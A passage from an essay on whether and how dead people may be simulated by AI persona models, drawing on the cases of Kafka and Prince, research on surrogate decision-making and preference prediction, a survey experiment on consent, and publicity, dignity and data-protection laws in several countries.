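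Brod has a point that Kafka's choice of executor is also evidence of what he wanted. But Kafka may have had nobody else he trusted, and if Brod's argument worked in general, a friend could escape any request by announcing beforehand that he would ignore it. Kafka also spent his last weeks correcting proofs of a new book of stories, which is odd for someone who wanted his writing to disappear. However, he had chosen to finish and release those stories, so publishing them was consistent with wanting the unfinished novels burned. On balance, the notes probably did express what he wanted.

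Many readers are glad that Brod disobeyed Kafka, but their gladness is at most a reason to override Kafka's wishes, not evidence of what he wanted. Kafka's instructions are also relevant to anyone who would now train a persona model on his letters. He wanted the letters burned unread, so he would hardly have wanted software to imitate them.

### Prince's remarks and the Super Bowl

The musician Prince left no deed of this kind, and the law firm Keystone Law contrasts his planning with Williams's. But in 1998 *Guitar World* asked him whether he would consider using digital editing to jam with an artist from the past, as Okayplayer's *'It Really Is Demonic'* recounts. The Fader's *Prince hated holograms before they were even invented* (2018) reprints his answer. He called the idea demonic and said that if he had been meant to play with Duke Ellington, they would have lived in the same age.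 He then brought up "Free as a Bird", which the surviving Beatles had built around an old recording of John Lennon's voice, and said, "That'll never happen to me." He added that preventing it was one reason he wanted artistic control.

Before the February 2018 Super Bowl in Minneapolis, Prince's home town, the gossip site TMZ reported that Justin Timberlake would perform with a hologram of Prince at half-time. Sheila E., Prince's former drummer, tweeted that Prince had told her "don't ever let anyone do a hologram of me". His brother Omarr Baker also objected, TheWrap (2018) reported. Timberlake instead sang Prince's "I Would Die 4 U" while footage from the film *Purple Rain* played on a huge hanging sheet. The family's Twitter account called it a "beautiful tribute". Live Design's *Prince Projection At The Super Bowl LII Halftime Show* reports that the producers had worked with the estate,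 and quotes a member of the production who said they had never contemplated a hologram.

Sheila E.'s tweet is a second-hand report of a private conversation, but it agrees with an interview published twenty years earlier, so there is little reason to doubt it. It is less clear exactly what Prince had refused. If he objected only to holograms, the show's projection respected his wishes. But the interviewer had asked about playing with dead musicians, and "Free as a Bird" used Lennon's own singing. Prince seems to have objected to putting dead artists into performances they never agreed to join. The projection did roughly that, though with footage he had made and released himself.

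The family's approval is evidence of what the family could accept, but it doesn't establish what Prince wanted. The Fader notes that his sister Tyka Nelson had been considering hologram concerts only months before. A persona model of Prince would be much harder to defend than the projection, because it would attribute new words to him as well as put him in a new performance.

### How far consent reaches

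Prince was at least responding to a technology that already existed. Most people who left recordings or letters had no idea that software might one day produce new sentences in their style. Now that HereAfter has closed, a daughter might take the stories her father recorded for it, give them to a general chatbot and ask it to speak as him. He agreed to make the recordings and let his family hear them, but that doesn't mean he agreed to have a chatbot speak as him.

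Generating new sentences also changes what the father risks. Playback can, at worst, bring up an old story at an awkward moment. A generative model may make him appear to forgive a brother he never forgave, or to tell his daughter which of her children he liked best. His willingness to accept the risks of playback is therefore weak evidence that he would have accepted those of a generative model.

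People always give things away without foreseeing every use, so a permission can reasonably extend to new technology that serves the same purpose and adds no risk the person would have wanted to think about. Someone who left letters to a library in 1970 did not foresee digital scans, but few people would say the library needs new permission to make them, because a scan, like the reading room, lets people read what the donor wrote. The permission does not extend to generating new statements in the donor's voice, because that use does not meet both conditions.

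How much a refusal covers also depends on the reason for it. Prince wanted control over his performances, and that reason applies to language models even though he had never heard of them. If a man refused a hologram only because the early ones looked crude, his refusal is much weaker evidence that he would object to a convincing one. If nobody knows the reason, reading the refusal broadly is safer, because the family can reconsider later as long as it keeps the material.

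Payment can make it less clear what a person has permitted. *Towards Post-mortem Data Management Principles for Generative AI* (2025) discusses Meta's "Project Warhol", which pays people to record facial expressions, speech and small talk for realistic avatars. The participants are volunteers and know what they are helping to build, but the paper warns that the avatars may persist indefinitely after the participants die. A person can willingly sell these recordings without having decided whether an avatar of them should be used after their death.

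People can also authorize a relative or friend to use their data instead of agreeing to a particular product. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska distinguish people who supply data for their own simulation, people who agree that a relative or friend may supply it, and people whose data someone supplies without their explicit and meaningful consent. A woman who tells her sister "use my messages however you like" has left the choices to her sister, including some she never thought of. Her permission is a strong basis for what the sister does but a poor one for what the provider does later, since the woman trusted her sister's judgment and may not have known which company would be involved.

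### Express wishes, substituted judgment and best interests

Doctors have long faced a similar problem with patients who can no longer speak for themselves. If the patient left clear instructions, doctors try to follow them. Otherwise, as the 2025 review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* explains, they rely on two standards. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, and the best-interests standard means choosing what most promotes the patient's well-being.

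The best-interests standard is poorly suited to the dead. An unconscious patient may still recover or suffer pain, so a decision can improve their future. A dead person has at most interests in reputation, privacy and self-presentation, and philosophers disagree about whether these survive death. A family deciding what would be best for a dead mother is also likely to choose what would be best for the family.

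*Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides substituted judgment into a counterfactual question about what the person would have decided in the present circumstances if able to decide, and a moral claim that others ought to act on the answer. Someone can answer the question correctly and still reject the claim, for example because a mourner's need is more urgent than a mild preference of the dead person.

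The counterfactual question is also easy to manipulate. Ruth refused a simulation without knowing how badly her son would sleep after her death. She might not have refused if she had known, but adding enough facts of this kind can turn almost any refusal into consent, and the person adding them is often the one who wants the simulation. Substituted judgment is better for filling gaps in what someone said than for replacing it. A clear refusal should stand unless there is good evidence that the person was mistaken about something that mattered to them. For example, a woman might have refused because she thought the software would publish her medical records.

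### How often relatives guess right

Substituted judgment assumes that somebody can tell what the person would have wanted. Researchers have tested this in medicine by asking patients what treatment they would want in an imagined situation, and separately asking relatives to predict the answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz et al., 2006) pooled 16 such studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who decide for them. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. They did no better if the patient had chosen them or if the two had discussed treatment beforehand.

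The 2024 review *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* found similar agreement overall, with a median of 71%, but individual studies ranged from 33% to 100%. Some of these studies did find that talking helps. In a 1994 study of 50 pairs, surrogates who had discussed preferences with the patient were markedly more accurate. In a 1997 study, surrogates did better after listening to the patient talk about values with a researcher. Shalowitz and colleagues' finding about discussion is an average, so some conversations may still have been useful.

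Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025), in *I Wish I Knew*, studied 667 people aged 50 and over in Switzerland whose partners had answered the same questionnaire. The share who correctly reported a partner's preference ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question. On eleven matters, such as dying at a chosen place or not being a burden, participants picked their partner's exact answer on a four-point scale for an average of 5.1. The average rose to 8.6 when they only had to be right about whether the matter was important to the partner at all. More than 80% thought they knew their partner's wishes rather well or very well. Those people were more accurate than the rest, but participants were overconfident overall.

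In the Swiss sample, 63% of people wanted resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped, so a stranger who answered "yes" for everyone would have been right 63% of the time. A relative who is right in 68% of cases may therefore be drawing on less personal knowledge than it seems.

Relatives also tend to mistake their own preferences for the patient's. Meier and colleagues cite earlier research in which surrogates often did this. The interview and survey study *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should respect their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. This bias matters more for persona models than for medicine, because the relative who says "she would have loved this" is often the one who wants to talk to her again. Couples may have discussed resuscitation, but very few can have discussed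 simulation, so 68% is probably an optimistic guess for how well relatives would do.

Even so, relatives are often the only people with relevant memories. The University of Cambridge reports that Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska think a ban on simulating people who never consented is unfeasible, and that they want services to ask users questions such as whether they ever spoke with the person about how that person would like to be remembered. This question is sensible because it asks for a memory, which is harder to make up without noticing than a general impression of what the person would have liked.

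### Predicting preferences with software

If relatives are wrong a third of the time, a statistical model might do better. Annette Rid and David Wendler formally proposed one in 2014. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their circumstances, values and treatment preferences. Software would then use characteristics such as age, education and religion to estimate what an incapacitated patient would want. Critics replied that this treats the patient as a member of a group. A devout 80-year-old, for example, may have had her own reasons for wanting something that few other devout 80-year-olds want.

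In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed predicting a patient's treatment preferences with a language model further trained on material about that patient. Their later paper, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, compares the result to a "digital psychological twin". It would be technically close to a persona model, but it would be used to advise doctors and families about one decision, not to keep anyone company.

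Some evidence suggests that such predictions can work. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) describes an earlier project that built simulations of more than 1,000 people from interviews and reported 85% relative accuracy on a large American social survey. That score compares the simulation's accuracy with how consistently people repeat their own answers, so it does not mean that 85% of the predictions were right. The paper itself is about how such twins distort people. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025) reports 86.7% agreement with an AI agent built to represent a person's values, in an experiment on planning for future medical care. This figure is not comparable with the relatives' 68%, because the questions and methods were different. Both projects also worked with living people, who could give interviews and tell the researchers when the software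 was wrong.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a 2026 critique, rejects the proposal in favour of a different AI tool. Earp and his co-authors reply that some of the objections have weight but do not rule out developing the predictor. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had made such decisions for patients supported the idea of a predictor, but many wanted surrogates, rather than the patient's preferences, to determine what happens. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests. So even a perfect prediction might not settle a family argument if some members never accepted that the dead person's preference should determine the outcome.

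### Asking the persona model for permission

Suppose a mourner asks a persona model, "Do you mind that I made you?" and it answers warmly that it is glad to be there. That answer is evidence about the dead person only if the model reproduces the person's views on being simulated. Nobody can tell whether it does without independent evidence of those views, such as a letter or a remembered conversation, and anyone who has that evidence doesn't need to ask the model. Using the answer to justify the model assumes that the model is already a good guide to what the person wanted, which is the point in question.

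Researchers could indirectly test software that predicts whether a dead person would have agreed to be simulated. They could build predictors for thousands of living people, ask those people whether they would agree, and measure how often the predictors were right. If they did well, a prediction about a dead person from a similar background, with a similar amount of material, would be some evidence of what that person wanted, much as a medical test is informative about a patient who was not in the trial. But that would be a reason to trust a separately tested predictor that gives a probability, not a companion chatbot answering in character. The chatbot's instructions may come from someone hoping for a yes, and it may agree simply because its makers trained it to be pleasant.

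Testing can't solve two further problems. Making the prediction requires feeding the dead person's private messages to software, which they might also have refused. And even a correct prediction that someone would consent isn't consent. A friend who correctly predicts that I would lend him my car still doesn't have my permission if he takes it without asking. Although a prediction may be the best guide available after a death, the dead person has no chance to refuse.

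### What to do when the person said nothing

Most people say nothing about whether they want to be simulated, so the rule for silence will decide more cases than any of the evidence above. If families and lawmakers don't choose a rule, companies may choose one for them. *Big Tech is Becoming the Executor of the Dead* (Bennett and Bennett, 2026) notes that in December 2025 Meta obtained a patent on software that would keep liking posts and writing comments for absent users, including dead ones. OpenAI's 2023 rules, quoted by Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska, allowed a chatbot to simulate a real person if that person had explicitly consented or if the chatbot carried a label such as "simulated" or "parody". A label protects users from confusion, but it doesn't protect someone who would have refused to be simulated.

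The legal scholar Iwasaki ran a survey experiment on 222 American adults in August 2023. They read about Catherine, an invented woman in her twenties who dies in a car accident. Her grieving friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, audio and pictures, but do not know what she would have thought. Participants rated how acceptable this was on a five-point scale. Iwasaki then told a random half that Catherine had agreed to being recreated this way while alive, told the other half that she had objected, and asked everyone to rate it again.

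| What participants knew about Catherine | Acceptable | Neutral | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her wishes were unknown | 11.3% | 12.2% | 76.6% |
| Her wishes were unknown, but her parents agreed | 27.0% | 16.2% | 56.8% |
| She had agreed | 57.9% | 16.7% | 25.4% |
| She had objected | 2.8% | 8.3% | 88.9% |

Participants treated Catherine's silence much more like a refusal than like consent. Her parents' agreement made the simulation more acceptable, but not as acceptable as her own consent did. Even when Catherine had agreed, a quarter of participants found the simulation unacceptable. When participants imagined themselves in her place, 58.6% would not want their friends to simulate them, 27.9% would agree, and the rest were neutral. Only 16.7% would agree when they imagined being her parents.

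Iwasaki tentatively concludes that the law should require people to opt in to being simulated, partly because stating a wish takes effort. People who mildly dislike the idea may not bother to object if simulation is allowed by default, and people who mildly like it may not bother to opt in if it is forbidden. When most people dislike the idea, a permissive default goes against more people's wishes. Iwasaki also assumes that relatives rarely gain much from simulating someone who would have hated it, but Ruth's son may be an exception.

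The experiment is useful but narrow. It had no group that received no new information, and everyone read the same story, about a young woman, her friends and an android. In *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave*, a national survey in the United States, Arbel and Lopez (2025) found broad support for family-controlled memorials and educational uses. Most respondents rejected commercial and political uses, even by relatives. Arbel and Lopez therefore propose that courts presume permission for family memorials and education unless someone shows otherwise, and forbid other uses without explicit consent. The two findings may not conflict, since a group of friends ordering an android is different from a widow keeping a private archive that answers questions.

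A simple calculation shows how the default can depend on the use. Let q be the share of silent people who would have objected. Let c1 be the cost of simulating someone who would have objected, and c2 the cost of refraining when the person would have agreed. Simulating silent people then has an average cost of q × c1, and refraining has an average cost of (1 − q) × c2. So the survivors should simulate only if

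q × c1 < (1 − q) × c2.

Suppose 40% would object, so q = 0.4, and a wrongful simulation is three times as bad as a missed one. If c2, the harm of a missed simulation, is 1, the expected harm is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 from simulating and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 from refraining, so the survivors should refrain. At this ratio of harms, simulating is justified only if q is below one quarter. If only 20% would object to a private family memorial, the expected harms are 0.6 and 0.8, so simulating is better. With Iwasaki's 58.6% as q, refraining is better even if both mistakes are equally bad, and simulating is better only if a missed simulation is more than about 1.4 times as bad as a wrongful one.

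Evidence about the individual changes q, but how much it does so depends heavily on whether the person giving it has something to gain. In the 40% case, suppose a sister says that the dead woman would have agreed. If sisters are right 68% of the time, both when the woman would have agreed and when she would have objected, the chance that she would have objected falls to about 24%, which is just low enough to go ahead. But if sisters who want a simulation say the same of half the women who would have objected, the chance is still about 33%, and the family should refrain. If the sister would have said yes regardless, the chance stays at 40%.

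The formula assumes that one person's loss can offset another's, although c1 falls mostly on the dead person and c2 mostly on the mourner. Someone who thinks the dead can't be harmed will set c1 low, or base it only on the effects on living people. Anyone who thinks people have a right not to be simulated will reject the calculation, because rights are supposed to hold even when breaking them would do more good. The formula also assigns the same loss to everyone who objects, though one person might have found the idea slightly tasteless and another horrifying.

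A family that keeps a dead person's messages can still decide to simulate the person next year, but once it has done so it can't forget what the model said, even if it switches the model off. This is another reason to wait when there is little evidence of what the person wanted, though waiting may harm a mourner who needs help now. The share q also isn't fixed, because people respond to the rule. If everyone knew that silence meant permission, more of those who object would say so, and those who stayed silent would be more willing, as a group, than silent people are today. That would only happen if objecting were easy and people widely knew they had to do it, and it would come too late for everyone who has already died.

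## What the law protects after death

Relatives usually have no legal duty to respect a dead woman's wishes about being simulated, even if they have good evidence that she would have refused. In England and most American states, nobody can sue over a libel against a dead person, and most privacy claims end when the person dies. Lawmakers and courts have made exceptions that let heirs own a dead person's likeness as property, protect the dead person's dignity, or govern what happens to the data in online accounts.

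An invented case can test how far each of these goes. Anna, a retired nurse, was never a public figure. Like Ruth, she left a letter refusing to be simulated. After Anna dies, her daughter Nina copies ten years of Anna's text messages from her own phone into a general chatbot and tells it to answer as her mother. The chatbot only writes text, and Nina shows it to nobody.

### Likeness as property

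The right of publicity is a legal right to control commercial use of a person's name, voice or likeness. The United States has no federal right of publicity, but many states have their own, and in some it continues after the person dies.

Since 1985 California has let heirs sue anyone who uses a dead person's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising without permission. Films, books, songs and similar works fell outside the law under what the California Senate Judiciary Committee calls the "expressive works" exemption. A studio could put a computer-made copy of a dead actor in a new film without asking anyone. The California Legislature's *AB 1836* (2024) narrowed the exemption by amending section 3344.1 of the Civil Code. Since January 2025, anyone who produces or distributes a digital replica of a dead person in an audiovisual work or sound recording has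 needed permission. A digital replica is a highly realistic computer-made imitation that people can readily identify as that person's voice or appearance.

New York passed its first law of this kind, section 50-f of the Civil Rights Law, in 2020. It covered digital replicas of dead performers only in certain scripted works and live concerts, and only if the public was likely to think that the heirs had approved. A notice in the credits that the heirs had not approved was enough to avoid liability. The New York State Senate's *S. 8391* (2025) removed both the requirement that the public was likely to be misled and the exception for disclaimers. People who use a replica are now liable if they knew that it was a replica and that nobody entitled to authorise it had done so. According to the law firm Mitchell Silberberg & Knupp, the change dates from 11 December 2025, when the governor signed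 it. *Publicity Rights Are Expanding in the Shadow of the First Amendment* notes that liability also no longer requires commercial use.

Tennessee has protected names and images after death since 1984. Its ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, added voices, including simulated ones. The act forbids making someone's voice or likeness available to the public while knowing that the person, or their heirs if the person is dead, did not authorise it. It also forbids distributing software whose main purpose is to produce someone's voice or likeness without permission.

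The U.S. Congress has been considering the *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill that would give everyone, living or dead, a national right over digital replicas of their voice and appearance. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June, according to the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn's *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026). Blackburn tried to advance it on the Senate floor on 30 September, but Ted Cruz, a fellow Republican, blocked it, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026). The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027.

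| Law | Whom it covers | How long after death | What a court can award |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, section 3344.1 | People whose name, voice or likeness had commercial value when they died or because they died | 70 years | At least $750 for goods and advertising; at least $10,000 for digital replicas |
| New York, section 50-f | The same group, if they lived in New York when they died; for digital replicas, only professional performers | 40 years | At least $2,000, plus the user's profits |
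| Tennessee, ELVIS Act | Everyone | 10 years, then for as long as the heirs keep using the likeness commercially | Actual losses, profits and an order to stop |
| NO FAKES (bill only) | Everyone | 10 years, renewable five years at a time up to 70 | As introduced, at least $5,000 per work from an individual and $25,000 from most companies |

The California and New York laws leave out most people, because few have a name or face that anyone would pay to use. The phrase "because of that person's death" extends the laws to some people who were unknown while alive, such as the victim of a notorious murder. New York's rule on digital replicas is narrower and covers only people who made a living by acting, singing, dancing or playing an instrument. The heirs of a dead novelist or senator can therefore object to a T-shirt with the person's face on it, but not to a talking replica in a film.

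All four laws make exceptions for news, criticism, satire, parody and biography. In California, a biographical film may include a replica of its subject, and may fictionalise a little, unless the makers intend viewers to mistake the replica for an authentic recording and viewers do so. A documentary could clone a dead politician's voice to read their letters if it made clear that the recording was new. The current text of NO FAKES is stricter, because a false impression of authenticity removes the exception whatever the makers intended. New York's exception for showing a dead performer as themselves does not cover live musical performances, so a hologram concert needs permission.

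Under these newer rules, a disclaimer does not replace permission where permission is otherwise required. New York dropped its disclaimer provision, and NO FAKES, as introduced, expressly ruled out a disclaimer as a defence. New York's old rule kept audiences from being misled about whether the heirs had approved, while the new one gives the heirs control even when nobody is misled.

AB 1836 added a claim about replicas to section 3344.1 but left in place an older clause that limits liability to the use of a likeness on products, in services or in advertising. A film-maker could argue that this clause also limits the replica claim. The wording gives that argument some support, but it would probably fail because the legislature plainly meant to cover replicas in creative works.

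### The heirs' permission and the dead person's refusal

Under all these laws, the current holder of the right decides whether to permit a simulation. In California, people can pass the right on by contract, trust or will. If a will doesn't mention it, the right goes to whoever receives the rest of the estate, so a hospital that is left "everything else" also receives this right.

If the right passes to the family by default, the spouse gets half and the children share the other half. People who together hold more than half can decide for everyone. If an actor leaves a husband and two children, for example, the husband holds half and each child holds a quarter. He can't license a replica alone, and the two children can't do so together, but he and either child hold three quarters and can overrule the other child. The actor's wishes don't affect this calculation. If there is no will and no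 close family, the right ends, so people with nobody to defend them get no protection.

The California Legislature left room for planning. Someone can put the right into a trust with binding restrictions, as Robin Williams did, and trust law then requires the trustee to follow them. Contracts that people sign about their likeness while alive also remain valid after they die. A refusal in a letter, like Anna's, does not bind the heirs in the same way. They can use it as a reason to say no, or ignore it and sell a licence.

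Two of these laws may punish heirs for respecting a refusal. In Tennessee, heirs can lose the right if they make no commercial use of the likeness for two years after the first ten. NO FAKES would let the right lapse after ten years unless the holder could show authorised public use during the last two. If a schoolteacher had refused every kind of simulation and her heirs honoured her wish by publishing nothing, they would lose their power to stop strangers from simulating her. The rule sensibly keeps forgotten rights from blocking historians and film-makers for decades, but it assumes that nobody cares about an unused likeness, when the dead person may have asked for it to be left unused.

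The Senate committee partly fixed this problem for entertainers. Under its amended text, a person's likeness counts as in public use if a recording or film of them is on sale. Williams's foundation could therefore renew his right by pointing to his films, without licensing a replica. The amendment would not help people who left no films or recordings. The families of private people who died ten years or more before the bill became law would fare worst, because they could register a right only by showing that someone had recently used the dead person's likeness in public.

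None of this helps Anna much. California's and New York's laws don't cover her, because her name and likeness have no commercial value. Tennessee's law and the NO FAKES Act cover everyone, but Nina's chatbot imitates only Anna's writing, not her voice or appearance, and Nina has not made it available to the public. If Nina later added a cloned voice and posted the conversations online, Tennessee's law could apply, but if she were also Anna's only heir, the only permission she would need is her own.

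The software rules in NO FAKES come closer to covering companies that simulate the dead. They would make a company liable if it marketed a service designed to produce a replica of a "specifically identified individual" without authorisation. A general chatbot isn't such a service. A firm that offers to replicate any customer's mother is harder to classify, because its advertisements don't identify a particular person, but each customer does when ordering.

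### Dignity and personality

German courts started from the idea that a person's dignity deserves protection even after death. Their leading case concerned *Mephisto*, Klaus Mann's 1936 novel about an actor who advances his career by accommodating the Nazis. Readers recognised the actor as Gustaf Gründgens, who died in 1963. Gründgens's adopted son sued to stop a West German publisher from publishing the book, and won. In 1971 the Federal Constitutional Court left the ban in place after its judges split three to three.

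The court distinguished two constitutional protections. The right to develop one's personality freely belongs only to the living, because a dead person's personality can no longer develop. The state's duty to protect human dignity continues after death, so nobody may degrade a person even after that person has died. This protection has no fixed term, but it weakens as memories of the person fade. Judges must also weigh it against artistic freedom in each case. This makes outcomes less predictable than under California's list of exceptions, and a modern reader may well think the judges gave a serious novel too little weight.

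After Marlene Dietrich died in 1992, the producer of a musical about her life licensed her name and picture for merchandise, including a special edition of a car. Her daughter and only heir sued. In 1999 the Federal Court of Justice decided that the commercial side of a personality right passes to the heirs, who can claim damages when someone else exploits it. But the heirs must use it in line with the dead person's stated or presumed wishes. In a later case about the actor Klaus Kinski, the court limited this commercial protection to ten years after death. Protection for dignity can last longer, but relatives who rely on it can generally get only an order to stop the offence, not money.

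The Dietrich rule comes closer to enforcing prior wishes than anything in the American statutes. A German heir who licensed a talking simulation of Dietrich for perfume advertisements, against her known wishes, would be misusing the right. The rule's weakness is enforcement, because someone else has to complain if the only heir is the one misusing the right. To protect the dead person's dignity, the courts also let close relatives act, along with anyone the person appointed for the purpose. Someone who distrusts their heirs can therefore name a friend to defend their dignity, which is probably the most useful step for a German who fears being simulated.

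Anna would still have trouble stopping Nina. Nina isn't selling anything, so the rule about commercial use hardly helps Anna. An affectionate chatbot that only one person uses is also far from the degradation at issue in the *Mephisto* case. Anna's lawyer could argue that turning her private messages into a machine that speaks for her, after she had refused, is degrading even if every answer is kind. That argument has some force, but the leading cases concerned things that other people would see. Anna would have a much stronger case if the simulation made her confess to cruelty towards her patients and Nina showed it to former colleagues.

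China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, protects dead people more explicitly. Under article 994, the spouse, children and parents of a dead person can sue anyone who harms that person's name, likeness, reputation, honour, privacy or remains. If none of them is alive, other close relatives can sue. The article sets no fixed term, so the protection lasts as long as a close relative is alive to sue. Courts can order the offender to stop, apologise or pay compensation. Other articles forbid forging someone's likeness by technical means, extend similar protection to voices, and permit reasonable use for purposes such as news reporting and teaching.

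Article 994's list includes privacy, so it covers more of a case like Anna's than a right over faces and voices would. If Nina's brother learned that she had put their mother's medical worries into a commercial chatbot, he could at least argue that she had harmed their mother's privacy. But Nina has the same standing as he does, and the article does not give Anna's letter priority over either of them. It lets relatives defend the dead person as they see her, and if they all like the simulation, no one else can sue.

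China also regulates the companies that build such systems. Its 2023 rules on synthetic media require providers of tools for altering faces or voices to tell users to inform the person concerned and get that person's separate consent. The dead can't consent, and the rules don't specify who may consent for them. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) reports that on 10 April 2026 five government agencies issued newer rules for AI that acts like a person. Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026) confirms that these came into force on 15 July.

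These newer rules mostly protect the person talking to the simulation. Singer and Sheehan (2026), of the Carnegie Endowment, describe the draft as an attempt to reduce addiction and other psychological harm from chatbots and AI companions. A Chinese service that simulates mothers may therefore owe duties to Nina as a vulnerable user, while Anna's protection still comes from the Civil Code. Protecting Nina can conflict with protecting Anna. A provider that kept the simulation gentle to avoid distressing Nina might make it say things Anna would have hated.

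### Denmark's deepfake bill

Denmark has tried to protect ordinary people's voices and faces through its Copyright Act. The government introduced a bill to do this on 8 October 2026, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). The culture minister, Zenia Stampe, said she hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). In January, the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) had described an earlier plan for it to take effect in July.

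In its draft form, the law forbids making a realistic digital imitation of someone's physical characteristics available to the public without that person's consent. Protection lasts until 50 years after the year of death, whether or not the person was famous. Caricature, satire, parody, pastiche and social criticism are generally exempt, unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers other people's rights or important interests. The IPKat's *Deepfakes*, a guest post on an intellectual property blog, adds that courts should read the exceptions in line with the European right to free expression.

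The main remedy is to have the imitation removed. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires online platforms to act on notices about illegal content, and the Danish law would make an unauthorised imitation illegal. *Denmark’s unique deepfake law* (Olson, 2026) presents the law as a takedown tool that individuals can use themselves, with effects beyond Denmark. Removal suits a grieving family better than a lawsuit for damages, because most such families want the video gone.

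It is less clear whose consent counts after a death. The Danish draft refers to the consent of the person imitated. Read literally, it would forbid publishing a realistic imitation of a dead person for half a century after the death unless that person had agreed while alive, whatever the children wanted. This would protect prior wishes more strongly than any American statute does, and would treat silence as refusal, much as the participants in Iwasaki's experiment did. If courts let the heirs consent instead, the Danish right would work much like California's, except that it would cover everyone.

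Melian Pérez and Herrerías Castro (2026) contend in *Copyright or personality rights?* that Denmark's proposal is fundamentally flawed and that copyright is the wrong basis for it. Copyright normally protects works that people create, and a face isn't a work. The objection matters after death because heirs can inherit copyright and sell it. People who object to being imitated usually want respect, and they may not want their children to be able to sell the right to their likeness. Denmark's government does have a practical reason to use copyright, since platforms already have procedures for copyright complaints and the system works quickly. Cyprus made a similar choice in March 2026, when its parliament added a right against deepfakes to the copyright law, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Identity in the Age of Synthetic Doubles*.

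The Danish rule would not affect Nina. Her chatbot imitates her mother's way of writing, not any physical characteristic. She also hasn't published it, and according to a commentary on the legal site Mondaq, the Danish provision covers publishing a deepfake but not making one. Even a talking video of Anna would be lawful under this provision if it stayed on Nina's computer.

### Data and online accounts

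A persona model needs data about the person it simulates, so control over a dead person's data could stop anyone from building a simulation. In Europe, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see, correct and sometimes delete data that organisations hold about them, but it does not apply to the personal data of the dead. Member states can make their own rules for that data, and they have made very different ones.

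Some of Anna's messages mention a friend who was having treatment for depression. The GDPR protects what Anna wrote about the friend, who is alive, but not what Anna wrote about herself, because it excludes the dead. Nina can probably rely on the exemption for purely personal or household activities. The company running the chatbot can't, and it has duties towards the friend when it stores the messages. Under European data law, the friend therefore has a stronger claim to get the passages about her removed than Anna has to get the whole simulation stopped.

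Since 2016, French law has allowed anyone to leave directives about keeping, deleting or passing on their personal data after death, and to name someone to carry them out. A person can give directives to a particular company, such as a social network, but accepting the company's general terms doesn't count as giving them. The terms also can't remove a person's right to leave directives. If there are no directives, the heirs can obtain what they need to settle the estate, receive data that resembles family keepsakes, and have accounts closed.

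This system puts the dead person's instructions first and uses the heirs' choices to fill the gaps, which is the right order if prior wishes matter at all. If Anna had been French, she could have told her email provider to delete everything. Her directive would have stopped the company from giving Nina the messages, but it was not designed to recover messages Anna had already sent. China's personal information law uses a similar order. Close relatives may view, copy, correct or delete a dead person's information for their own legitimate purposes, unless the dead person arranged otherwise.

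German law is more generous to heirs. In 2012 a 15-year-old girl died after being hit by an underground train, and her parents wanted to read her Facebook messages to learn whether she had killed herself. Facebook had turned the account into a memorial page and refused them access. In 2018 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that her contract with Facebook had passed to her parents as heirs, as letters and diaries would have. The judges found that neither her personality right nor data protection law prevented this. The same rule gives heirs the material for a persona model, even when their reasons are less serious than these parents' were.

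Nearly every American state has adopted some version of the Revised Uniform Fiduciary Access to Digital Assets Act, a model law from 2015. It governs when companies give a dead user's data to an executor or another fiduciary, meaning someone with a legal duty to act in another person's interests. A choice the user made in the company's online tool comes first, provided the user could change that choice at any time. Google's Inactive Account Manager, for example, lets people choose who gets their data. If the user made no choice there, instructions in a will, trust or power of attorney apply. The company's terms of service apply only if the user gave no instructions of either kind.

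The act gives private messages special protection. An executor can see their contents only if the user consented. Without consent, the executor normally gets only a catalogue of who exchanged messages and when, and the user can forbid even that. When a person leaves no instructions, the act therefore keeps the contents private, whereas the publicity statutes let the heirs decide.

The act also bars a fiduciary from using this authority "to impersonate the user". The drafters were probably thinking of an executor who logs in and writes to the dead person's friends. The wording could also cover an executor who obtains a dead mother's emails and uses them to make a chatbot that speaks as her, at least if the chatbot talks to other people. An executor who talks to the chatbot only in private is less clearly impersonating her, because nobody is deceived.

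Nina bypasses this system because she doesn't need anyone to open an account. She has had Anna's messages on her phone for years. Laws on data after death mostly regulate companies and executors, so they give Anna the least protection from the people she wrote to most, who are also the people most likely to want to simulate her.

### Proposals for a right to refuse

The legal scholar Victoria Haneman argues in "The Law of Digital Resurrection" (2025) that American law does little to stop someone from simulating a dead person without consent. She proposes giving the estate a limited right to have the dead person's data deleted, which it would have twelve months to exercise. The time limit is a compromise between the dead person's claim to be left alone and everyone else's interest in keeping records.

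Deletion has a practical advantage over the publicity statutes, because it works before a simulation exists and doesn't depend on whether the dead person was famous. It also avoids arguments over whether a chatbot is realistic, commercial or satirical. But the emails that a company could use to simulate Anna may also be the only record of how she met Nina's father, and one relative's request could destroy them for all the others. The family would lose less if the law let them forbid simulation while keeping the archive, though such a right would be harder to enforce.

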